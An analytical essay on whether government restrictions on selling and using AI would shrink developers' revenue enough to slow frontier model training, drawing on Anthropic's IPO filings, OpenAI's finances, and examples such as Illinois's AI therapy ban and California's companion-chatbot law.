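# Restricting AI Deployment to Cut the Revenue That Funds Frontier Training

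## The proposal and the steps it depends on

Some people who think advanced AI is arriving too fast have proposed slowing it indirectly, by restricting its sale and use. Governments would limit who may sell or use AI, for what purposes, or with how much autonomy. Developers would then earn less and their investors would expect lower returns, so developers would have less money for the computation needed to train their next models. Training itself would stay legal. The idea appeals mainly to people who doubt governments will ever agree to stop AI development outright.

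### Frontier training and what pays for it

A training run is the large computation that produces an AI model. The model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers set at random. Chips in a data center run text through the network, compare its prediction of each next fragment with the actual one, and adjust the numbers to make the predictions slightly more accurate. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. Later stages reward the model for solving problems or finishing tasks.

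Frontier training, the building of the most capable models, includes much more than one big run. Engineers first test designs in many smaller experiments, which use most of the chips. Research compute is the chips and data-center capacity used for experiments, final runs and other model development. The final run takes only about 10 percent of it, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay on slowdown policy.

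Each generation of models needs far more compute than the last because returns diminish steeply. A language model's prediction error falls as a power of the compute used to train it. Researchers at OpenAI reported an exponent of about 0.05 in 2020, which means that cutting the error by a tenth takes roughly eight times the compute. Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of training, but developers have tended to spend the savings on larger runs.

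Developers recover some of the cost through deployment, which means making a model available outside the company. They sell subscriptions to chat products and charge other businesses by the amount of text a model reads or writes. Running a finished model to answer these requests is called inference, and it uses the same kind of chips as research. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), described a flywheel in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*: compute powers research, research yields better products, products bring in revenue, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation."

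Friar's evidence is that OpenAI's revenue and compute both roughly tripled every year from 2023 to 2025. That fits the flywheel but does not show which drove the other. Friar mostly argues that compute drives revenue, saying that more compute would have brought in more customers sooner. The proposal also needs revenue to drive compute, so that less revenue means less compute. She asserts this without testing it, and as a finance chief she has reason to present spending and income as a self-feeding cycle.

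Revenue also matters as a signal to lenders and investors. Friar writes that OpenAI commits capital in stages as real demand appears. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), published six months later, she lists user growth, business contracts and revenue among the evidence behind investment decisions, and she describes separate roles for private capital, commercial partnerships and product revenue. A rule that shrank the market could therefore reduce both the cash coming in and the revenue that lenders and investors expect later. She also notes that companies must plan infrastructure years before they need it. Much of next year's compute is probably already on order, regardless of any law passed this year.

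### Three ways to shrink the market

A deployment restriction is a rule that limits who may sell or use AI, what it may be used for, or how autonomously it may act, without limiting training. Supporters of the proposal have three kinds in mind. A sector ban forbids AI in a line of work, such as psychotherapy or the grading of exams. A product safety rule requires a developer to meet a standard before or while selling a model, whether through tests, disclosures, a licence or liability for harm. A limit on agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision, restricts what they may do alone, for instance by requiring a person to approve every payment.

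Legislators have already drafted restrictions on AI deployment for other reasons. According to the magazine Reason, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deploying them.

Limits on agents would probably have the largest commercial effect, since Friar describes continuously running agents as the next phase of OpenAI's business. They are also the clearest case of a deployment restriction that leaves a company's internal use untouched. OpenAI says that agentic work in its coding tool Codex makes up 99.8 percent of the text its models write for its own employees each week.

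### Why it appeals to people who expect no halt

Many of the people most worried about advanced AI would prefer a much more direct measure. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, says it prefers an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI, with the monitoring to enforce it. The team calls the present arrangement, in which governments regulate AI companies lightly, extremely unsafe. One of its some 400 research questions is what levers exist besides control of compute and security. People who share the team's fears but don't expect a treaty have a strong reason to look for such levers. A deployment restriction is one that a single country or US state can pass without anyone else's consent.

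The proposal's other attraction is that it can win allies who have never thought about extinction. They support limits on AI because they fear for jobs, want to keep chatbots away from children, or have been harmed by a bad product. The Economic Policy Institute's *How a ban on enforcing state AI regulation harms worker power*, for example, defends state AI rules on the grounds that workers should control how employers use AI on the job, ideally through collective bargaining, and its argument does not involve frontier training.

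The strength of this support is less certain. The newsletter *AIPolitics 15* reports a Fox poll that asked people to name their top concern unprompted, and under 1 percent named one related to AI. It also discusses a hypothesis that a populist backlash would require unemployment to rise by about two percentage points, along with a clear story that AI was to blame. People may approve of a rule when a pollster describes it but not base their vote on it, while the companies that stand to lose sales will lobby hard.

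The researcher Katja Grace gives a more general reason for optimism in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She disputes the assumption, common at the time among people worried about AI, that slowing it was hopeless or extreme. She counts a decline in general funding for AI as one way of slowing it. She thinks similar rules could develop in different places without central agreement, much as many countries came to restrict human cloning. She adds that the rules need not be clever, since "ignorant regulations do just fine" at slowing a broad area of activity, usually by accident.

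She makes clear that this last point is a guess, and it only partly supports the proposal. Her examples of valuable technologies held back by caution include nuclear energy, genetically modified food and a strep A vaccine, for which US regulators barred human trials for decades. The vaccine rule stopped the research itself. A clumsy deployment restriction would certainly delay AI products reaching customers, but whether it would also slow the labs that develop them depends on how it affects their funding, which the regulator's ignorance does not determine.

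### Harmful uses and lucrative uses

The same statute can serve someone who wants to stop a harm and someone who wants to cut a developer's income, but the two would write it differently. If a ban on AI companions for children is meant to protect them, it succeeds when fewer children come to harm. Its drafters would try to keep lost sales small and would welcome a cheap way to make the product safe. Someone who wants to shrink research budgets would see cheap compliance as a failure and would target whichever use earns the most, harmful or not. Software written by AI agents for ordinary businesses would be a far better target for that purpose than companions for children, but far fewer parents would want it banned.

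So the coalition holds together only where the harmful uses of AI are also the ones that bring in revenue. Supporters can reply that their allies need not share their motive, and that one good justification is enough for a rule. That seems right for rules that would pass on their ordinary merits. But if a rule goes further than its public justification supports, a court or legislature that examines the justification will cut the rule back to fit.

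Some people who want AI development stopped also object on grounds of candor. In an essay on pauses, Connor Leahy and Gabe criticize those who privately want progress toward human-level AI to stop but, having decided this is infeasible, advocate only what seems feasible and are "tactical" about what they say. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, his colleague at the campaign group ControlAI, makes a related case against indirect measures. They reject a ban on new US data centers because it does not directly address the danger and leaves open the possibility of building dangerous AI. They want a prohibition on superintelligence itself. Their objection applies with more force to deployment restrictions, since a data-center ban would at least take chips away from training as well as from customers.

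The essay on slowdown policy reaches a similar verdict by matching each tool to the source of a harm. A tax on inference suits mass unemployment, because job losses depend on how widely businesses use capable AI. It is poorly suited to loss of control or catastrophic misuse, which come from how capable the models are, so the essay recommends limits on research compute for those dangers. A defender of the funding route can agree that a direct limit is the better tool but reply that it is the one legislatures are least likely to pass.

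### The exchange of December 2022

A short version of the funding argument appeared within a day of Grace's essay, in the comments on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post linking to the essay. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, objected that Grace had grouped very different things together. He proposed defining "slowing AI" as reducing the rate at which peak or average capabilities improve, "regardless of whether or how they are deployed." Under that definition, more restraint in deployment might not count as slowing AI.

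Another commenter, Seo Sanghyeon, answered that it would count, because restraining deployment would reduce funding and so slow the improvement of peak capability. He asked whether Brundage denied that restraint would reduce funding, denied that less funding would slow progress, or accepted both steps but rejected the argument for some other reason.

Brundage replied two days later without choosing one of the three. He said that progress is driven by falling compute costs, which had come mostly from general advances in semiconductors, investment in chips for video games, and weaker AI products such as machine translation. He described hiring researchers, improving algorithms and spending more on compute as "only somewhat tied" to deploying the most powerful models. His example was DeepMind, which made money from unglamorous services like speech synthesis and which its owner, Google, was said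 to treat as a long-term investment. He also thought companies could do much more to deploy safely without giving up much business, because safety was limited mostly by a shortage of good ideas and of people to carry them out.

Brundage disclosed elsewhere on the forum that he worked at OpenAI, so he knew the subject from the inside and his employer had a stake in it. He was careful to say, more than once, that these facts might change, and he cited data centers' growing share of revenue at Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, as a sign that they were changing.

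They have changed. Data centers now bring in most of Nvidia's revenue by far, so video games no longer explain much about the price or quality of AI chips. The claim that spending on compute is only loosely tied to selling the best models no longer fits OpenAI, whose finance chief presents that tie as the core of the business. Other parts of the reply hold up better. Semiconductors keep improving regardless of how regulators treat chatbots, and Google can still fund research from its other businesses. His remark about modest restraint also holds, which is a problem for the proposal, because a safety rule that companies can meet without losing customers doesn't reduce their budgets.

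### Four questions

Seo's challenge had two causal steps in it. Brundage's answer shows that it needs four, because a rule may cost a company little, and because a rich parent may cover the loss. The proposal works only if the answers to these questions come out the right way:

1. Does the rule cut revenue?
2. Does lost revenue cut research compute?
3. Does other money replace it?
4. Does less research compute slow capabilities?

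How much revenue a restriction removes depends largely on whether customers stop buying or switch to a permitted product, and on how much the restricted use earned in the first place. A company that loses sales may cut research, but it could instead cut something else, or even give researchers the chips that no longer serve customers. It could also get money from investors, a parent company or a government that regards AI as a strategic asset. A laboratory with less compute may still progress quickly if its researchers find better algorithms, or may catch up once the restriction ends. The essay on slowdown policy warns of such a rebound, since chips and algorithms keep improving during a slowdown.

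Grace complained that people in these debates treat any nonzero force as unlimited, so they dismiss a finite economic disincentive when they weigh it against the incentives to build AI. That is a good reason to ask how large each effect is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule removes 20 percent of a developer's revenue and the developer plans to cut research compute by 10 percent. Suppose also that new investment restores half of the cut and that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute. Progress then slows by about 2.5 percent, or nine days in a year. If investors instead expect many more such rules and withdraw funding that no one replaces, so that research compute falls by 40 percent, progress slows by about 23 percent, or nearly three months in a year. If investors stay and the developer gives its idle chips to its researchers, research compute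 rises and the rule speeds up progress.

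## Who pays for frontier training

A rule that cuts a developer's sales can only shrink its research budget if sales were paying for the research. How far they do so varies from company to company. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, it has also changed completely within a year. A budget identity, an equation that holds by definition, helps to keep track of the money:

**Research compute = revenue left after serving and selling + new equity and debt + money from a parent company's other business + state money + cash drawn down − other costs**

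Revenue left after serving and selling is what customers pay, minus the cost of inference compute, marketing, and the commission cloud companies keep when they resell a model. New equity is money from selling shares. New debt is borrowing, which at AI companies often means convertible notes, loans that investors can swap for shares. A parent company's other business is, for example, Google's advertising, which supports its AI laboratory. State money means grants, cheap public loans and public investment. Cash drawn down is savings from earlier years, and it is negative when a company adds to its savings. Other costs are mostly salaries, along with offices, lawyers and compute for free users.

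The two sides of the equation always balance, so it can't be used to predict what will change when revenue falls. A lab could spend less on research compute, shrink its payroll, raise more money from investors, or draw down its savings. The terms also overlap, since some state money already reaches Anthropic as equity. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that GIC, a sovereign wealth fund owned by Singapore, co-led a $30 billion investment in February 2026.

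### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic disclosed its accounts when it applied to list on the stock market. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. The filing included accounts to the end of June, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter.

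In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on compute for all purposes and made an operating loss of $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but this has little bearing on the research budget. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), $72.4 billion of the net loss came from convertible notes and similar instruments. These instruments became more valuable to investors as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss to Anthropic even though no cash left the company.

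Anthropic uses a single pool of compute for research and customers and does not disclose the split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates it by subtraction. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free use of Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the compute bill, for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its own models. This is the closest public figure for its research compute, though some internal use may have nothing to do with building models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that exceeds the whole compute bill. That figure is probably the full research and development expense, including researchers' pay.

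Selling is expensive too. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) puts sales, marketing and distribution at 19 percent of first-half revenue, which is about $3.1 billion. With that figure the identity looks like this:

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Serving paying customers | −2.4 |
| Sales, marketing and resellers' commission | −3.1 |
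| **Left after serving and selling** | **10.8** |
| Staff and all other costs | −5.6 |
| Operating loss (costs that revenue did not cover) | +0.7 |
| **Research compute, including internal use** | **5.9** |

The figure for staff and other costs is the amount needed to make the lines add up. On these numbers, customers paid for nearly everything, including the research. They covered a slightly larger share of the cash costs, because some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year, and that it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand.

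A year earlier, in the first half of 2025, Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept only 2 percent of its $1.16 billion of revenue after the costs of serving its models and selling them. That left about $23 million toward at least $1.2 billion of research compute, so investors were paying for practically all of it. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion for the whole of 2025.

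The effect of a restriction on research funding depends heavily on its timing. A law that halved Anthropic's sales in early 2025 would have cut the money available for research by about $12 million over six months, though it might also have frightened investors. The same law in early 2026 would have cut it by more than $5 billion.

Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Revenue grew 47 percent to $16.96 billion, after growing 144 percent the quarter before, but compute cost $9.86 billion, more than in the previous six months together. Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar of compute, down from $2.08 in the second quarter. The company attributed the loss to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge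 for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

### How much revenue Anthropic could lose

If a rule cut Anthropic's revenue and its serving and selling costs fell in proportion, Anthropic would still keep about 66 cents of each dollar after those costs. On the first-half figures, revenue could fall by about 45 percent, from $16.3 billion to $9 billion, before the amount kept no longer covered $5.93 billion of research compute.

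That calculation leaves out staff and all other costs, which came to another $5.6 billion. With those included, sales have no room to fall, since Anthropic already made a small operating loss. The 45 percent is only how far sales could fall with customers still paying for the research chips and someone else paying the researchers.

The assumption about serving costs is also generous. Anthropic buys most of its compute in advance and owes the money whether or not customers turn up. If the whole $8.95 billion bill stayed fixed and only selling costs fell, revenue could drop by about a third before it stopped covering compute. (Anthropic could then turn the spare chips over to its researchers, which complicates matters further.)

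Sacra reports that Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 September, or about $132 billion in total. Research compute at the first-half pace costs $11.9 billion a year, so these holdings would pay for about 11 years of it with no revenue from customers.

This estimate is also slightly too favorable to the company, because spending has risen. If research took two-thirds of the compute in the third quarter as well, it now costs about $26 billion a year, and $132 billion would last five years. But Anthropic's funds have also grown. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's own share of the proceeds at about $79.4 billion. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), Anthropic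 also expected $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which supply chips or computing capacity. If all of that arrives, the total is roughly $237 billion, not counting what Anthropic has earned or spent since September.

So a restriction could hurt Anthropic's sales badly and still leave it able to train models at today's scale for years.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

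Today's scale is not what Anthropic is planning for. It has signed a series of compute commitments, contracts to pay for future computing capacity, often whether or not it uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware sets out the terms of each. The five with the largest stated amounts are these:

| Supplier | Stated amount | Term | Average per year | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, starting in stages | $32 billion | Only after a default |
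| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37 billion at full delivery | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16 billion | Only if Google breaks the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion | Only if Amazon breaks the contract and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $7 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract and does not fix it, or for capacity it has not delivered |

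Together they come to an estimated $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. The $132 billion would pay for 11 years of research at the first-half pace, but only about 15 months of these bills. The larger sum after the listing would last a little over two years.

The estimate is crude because it spreads most of the contracts evenly over their terms, although payments will grow as capacity arrives. More than a third of the total is also the SpaceXAI contract, which Anthropic can soon cancel. The amended filing still supports the general size of the estimate. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, Anthropic has commitments of about $895.4 billion and expects to incur about $447.5 billion of that before the end of 2030, an average of $105 billion a year. Only $69.8 billion falls due in the first twelve months.

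From its annual and nine-month accounts, Anthropic spent about $21.8 billion on compute in the twelve months to September 2026, so even the $69.8 billion it has already contracted for would more than triple the bill in a year. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, traces the bill from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Growth close to that rate is already under contract until the autumn of 2027, and a deployment restriction passed this winter wouldn't cancel those contracts. Suppliers might still fail to deliver, and Anthropic warns in the amended filing that some may not be able to raise the money for the chips.

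Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $80 billion at the end of October. The run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025. The revenue Anthropic booked from July to September, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. Run rate gives a higher figure than this when a company is growing.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and it kept spending 19 percent of that on selling, it would have about $55 billion a year left, or $233 billion by the end of 2030. That is about $214 billion less than its $447.5 billion of purchase commitments through 2030. The $237 billion it would have in savings could just about cover the gap, before paying any staff. A permanent 20 percent cut in revenue would use up the savings before the end of 2030 and leave it more than $20 billion short, again before paying staff.

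These sums suggest that revenue matters much more for the growth of training than for its present level. They also suggest that a restriction would take some years to affect training, because Anthropic would first forgo contracts it has not yet signed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its existing commitments. If its sales stalled at $68 billion, Anthropic would have little reason to make new ones.

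Some evidence suggests that the contracts follow sales. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June. Its quarterly revenue rose almost sixfold over the same six months. But investors also put $95 billion into the company across two funding rounds in that period, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic signed the contracts because customers were paying, because it had cash from investors, or because it expected both sources of money to continue.

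Customers have committed to pay Anthropic far less than Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers. Kahn notes that many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than one quarter's sales. A rule that customers had to obey at once would reduce its income within weeks, while most of its compute bills would continue for years. A severe restriction would therefore probably cause Anthropic financial trouble, but it need not reduce research immediately, because the fixed bills are for the chips that researchers use.

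### OpenAI

OpenAI's figures are less reliable because it has not published them. It has filed confidentially for a listing, which it has put off until next year. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and a major investor in the company.

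In 2025, revenue covered about 38 percent of OpenAI's costs and about 36 percent of Anthropic's. Outside money paid for the rest. Since then, only Anthropic has published accounts that show revenue replacing outside money.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures may not be directly comparable. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic seems to book some sales through cloud platforms gross, while OpenAI books certain cloud sales net. Gross accounting counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the platform's commission as a cost, while net accounting counts only the developer's share as revenue. The same sale therefore looks larger on Anthropic's books, and almost half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the clouds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. The 66 cents in the dollar that Anthropic keeps is the safer figure to use,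 because it excludes the commission.

OpenAI's plans rely on growth even more heavily than Anthropic's contracts do. According to press reports in February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030 and more than $280 billion of revenue in that year. Revenue would have to grow more than twentyfold in five years. The plan is some months old and OpenAI may well have changed it, but a company aiming for anything like that growth can lose a large part of its research budget if it stops gaining customers, even if it keeps all the ones it has.

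### Google and Meta

Google and Meta pay for AI mostly with money from their other businesses. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from advertising, and an operating profit of about $129 billion. Meta had revenue of about $201 billion, almost all of it from advertising, and an operating profit of about $83 billion. Both profit figures are after deducting the pay of the companies' AI researchers.

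At the first-half pace, Anthropic's research compute would cost $11.9 billion a year, about 9 percent of Alphabet's 2025 operating profit or 14 percent of Meta's. Both companies have somewhat less cash to spare than their operating profit, because accountants spread the cost of a new data center over several years and both are building heavily. Still, neither company needs to sell AI subscriptions to keep training models.

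Google earns money from AI by selling its Gemini models and renting out capacity on chips it designs. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud, about $121.3 billion according to the amended filing, comes to roughly $17 billion a year. If a restriction ruined Anthropic, Google would lose a competitor, but it would also lose a customer worth about 4 percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, along with part of the value of its stake in the company.

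Meta's position is stranger because it is a large buyer of AI as well as a developer. Meta and Microsoft have spent billions of dollars as customers of Anthropic, but more recently both have pushed their staff toward tools they built themselves. A rule against selling AI to outside businesses would not apply to those tools. It would probably speed up the switch, since Meta could no longer buy the alternative.

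## How much revenue bans and product rules would remove

Three fractions, multiplied together, give an estimate of how much revenue a deployment restriction would remove:

**Revenue lost = share of revenue exposed × share of that use the rule stops × share of buyers who cannot switch to a permitted product, country or supplier**

The first fraction is the share of a developer's sales that the rule covers. The second accounts for the fact that most rules forbid only some versions of a use. The third excludes customers who find a legal substitute, and it must be weighted by spending because a few customers provide much of the revenue.

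The formula describes the industry as a whole. If a rule applies only to Anthropic and its customers move to OpenAI, Anthropic loses the sales, but the money can still fund frontier training at OpenAI. An estimate for one company has to count customers who switch to a rival as lost.

### What customers buy

OpenAI began 2026 with about 60 percent of its revenue coming from consumers and 40 percent from businesses. In August its CFO, Friar, told shareholders that businesses already brought in more than half of revenue, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. She had expected the two shares to be equal only at the end of the year. Business revenue grew 32 percent in July. IT之家 gives 20 percent as consumer growth that month, but 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%* gives it as the growth of the whole company, which would put consumer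 growth nearer 10 percent.

By late September OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion, more than 70 percent higher than at the start of July, and its business sales had more than doubled. Reuters attributed these figures to one unnamed source (Hu and Singh, *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*). If businesses brought in half of the revenue at the start of July, they brought in almost 60 percent by late September, so a rule on consumer chatbots could reach about 40 percent of OpenAI's sales.

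The source also claimed that OpenAI *generated* more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) reports that OpenAI *added* more than it added in all of 2025. That fits the other figures better, because a consumer run rate of $29 billion yields about $7 billion a quarter, less than the nearly $8 billion that consumers probably paid OpenAI in 2025.

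Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, so a rule about consumer chatbots would have little effect on its revenue. About $3.8 billion of its 2025 revenue, or 83 percent, came from customers who paid according to use, and $789 million came from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The research firm Emarketer expects 5.4 percent of US internet users to use Claude in 2026 and 36.6 percent to use ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

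Coding's share is harder to estimate because the disclosed figures sort revenue by customer and pricing, not by kind of work. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed a run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026. That was about 18 percent of the $14 billion total run rate Anthropic gave that month. Coding's full share must be higher, since many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools. Hindustan Times reports that much of Anthropic's growth since then has come from businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work.

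Anthropic also depends on a few very large buyers. Two customers each accounted for 12 percent of its 2025 revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer passed 10 percent, but the top five together made up about a quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. That is about $8.3 billion of the $33.25 billion in revenue for the period. Another 250 or so customers had each spent at least $10 million over twelve months. If a rule on coding agents led the top five to halve their spending, Anthropic would lose about 12 percent of its revenue.

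Reuters puts the US share of Anthropic's 2025 sales at nearly two-thirds, so a rule on use in the United States wouldn't reach the rest. Inside the US, enforcement might be fairly easy, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But customers who buy Claude there can often switch easily to a competing model on the same account.

### Sector bans

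Illinois passed the clearest example of a sector ban in August 2025, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. It forbids anyone to offer or advertise therapy, including therapy by AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes and, with the client's written consent, for some record-keeping around sessions. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions alone. The law took effect immediately, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada had passed a narrower law two months earlier that stops companies from claiming their AI can provide mental health care.

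Sellers adapted quickly. Slingshot AI blocked Illinois users from its therapy app, Ash, and Earkick changed how it described its chatbot. Makers of general chatbots had to change much less, because the Illinois law exempts self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. People in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT about a panic attack, and OpenAI can still collect their subscription fees.

Even a national version of the Illinois law would put only a small part of OpenAI's revenue at risk, and Illinois has less than 4 percent of the US population. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's own data and classified 1.9 percent of consumer messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. The share of revenue at risk could differ from the share of messages, since someone who subscribes mainly to have a confidant might cancel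 over a ban that affected only a few of their messages.

A sector ban could remove more revenue in finance, law or software, where customers spend heavily, but it would have fewer supporters there. Sector bans also tend to let licensed professionals buy AI for their own use, so a developer barred from offering therapy to clients may still sell to therapists.

### Product safety rules

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which give human-like answers and can sustain a relationship with the user, but not customer-service bots. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, they must also give a reminder every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. An injured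 user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

None of this requires an operator to turn away paying customers. Ten thousand successful claims at the $1,000 minimum would cost $10 million, compared with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion. A jury award to a bereaved family could be far larger, but it would add to the company's costs without reducing its sales.

The GUARD Act, a Senate bill of October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages, with fines of up to $100,000. Character.AI, which runs one of the best-known companion apps, decided that autumn to end open-ended chats for under-18s, while families were suing it. It said minors made up less than a tenth of its users. A ban would reduce such a company's revenue, but probably not by much, because minors are less likely than adults to have credit cards.

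Liability reaches more products. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people it injures can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Sellers can respond with insurance, contract terms between businesses, and tighter filters. But if a hospital chain decides not to buy on its lawyers' advice, liability has prevented a sale that no regulator banned. These lost sales could exceed the damages, but they are hard to measure because buyers don't report purchases they decided against.

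Rules that require testing before sale affect the most revenue because they cover every use of a model. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would enforce its disclosure requirements with a ban on deployment and a fine of at least $1 million a day, about half a percent of OpenAI's daily revenue at a $70 billion run rate. The ban would cost a developer more than the fine, but a developer waiting for clearance could keep selling its previous model, and most of its customers would probably stay.

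### Limits on agents

Lawmakers have mostly limited what AI may decide alone in particular settings, and have done little about agents in general. An Arizona law, in force since July 2026, stops health insurers from relying only on AI to deny a claim on medical grounds, and requires a medical director to review each denial personally. California's legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, in September 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and required a human reviewer when they relied mainly on its output.

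Both apply to the business that uses the AI, not the developer that sells it. An Arizona insurer can still pay for an agent that reads the file, checks the policy and drafts the denial for a doctor to sign or reject, so the developer may earn as much as it did before.

How much AI use a rule prevents depends on how often it requires human approval. Suppose a programmer can review and approve one item every two minutes, or 240 in an eight-hour day. If the rule requires one approval per finished task, she can oversee up to 240 tasks a day, more than most programmers would assign. If it requires approval of every action an agent takes, and each task involves 50 actions, she can oversee fewer than five. The agent would then spend most of the day waiting for approval, and a customer who pays by use would pay for very little.

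Anthropic's revenue would fall within days of the agents slowing down, because its business customers mostly pay by the amount of text the model processes. Monthly subscribers pay the same whether their agent works or waits, at least until they cancel. Agents are also the product both companies are counting on for growth.

A strict limit on agents therefore puts far more revenue at risk than a therapy ban or a companion rule. Testing before sale affects more sales, but it mostly delays them.

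### Putting numbers into the formula

The inputs below are assumptions. Disclosed revenue figures only loosely constrain the first column, and the other two columns are guesses about how customers would behave.

| Rule, applied across a developer's whole market | Revenue exposed | Use stopped | Buyers who can't switch | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI therapy | 2% | 80% | 50% | 0.8% |
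| Ban on companions for minors | 2% | 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Testing that keeps the newest models off sale | 50% | 25% | 70% | 9%, while the delay lasts |
| Strict approval rules for agents | 40% | 50% | 70% | 14% |

The last row assumes that agents bring in 40 percent of revenue, that half of their work becomes too slow or expensive to be worth buying, and that 70 percent of the affected spending would not move to other AI products. A US-only rule would remove about 9 percent of revenue, if Anthropic's US share of sales is typical.

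Anthropic's revenue could fall by roughly 45 percent and still cover the research chips, so a 14 percent loss is less than a third of the loss needed to cause a shortfall. Even a rule that covered every sale the company makes would cut revenue by only 35 percent if it stopped half of the use and 70 percent of buyers couldn't switch. A 45 percent loss would take something like a rule that covers 80 percent of sales and stops 80 percent of that use, with 70 percent of buyers unable to switch, which is close to a ban on selling AI to businesses.

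These assumptions could be too low or too high. If 25 percent of revenue is exposed, 30 percent of that is stopped, and half of the stopped revenue cannot switch, the loss is about 4 percent. If those shares are 60, 70 and 85 percent, the loss is about 36 percent. A strict limit on agents could therefore do minor or severe damage, but across these ranges the loss stays below the 45 percent.

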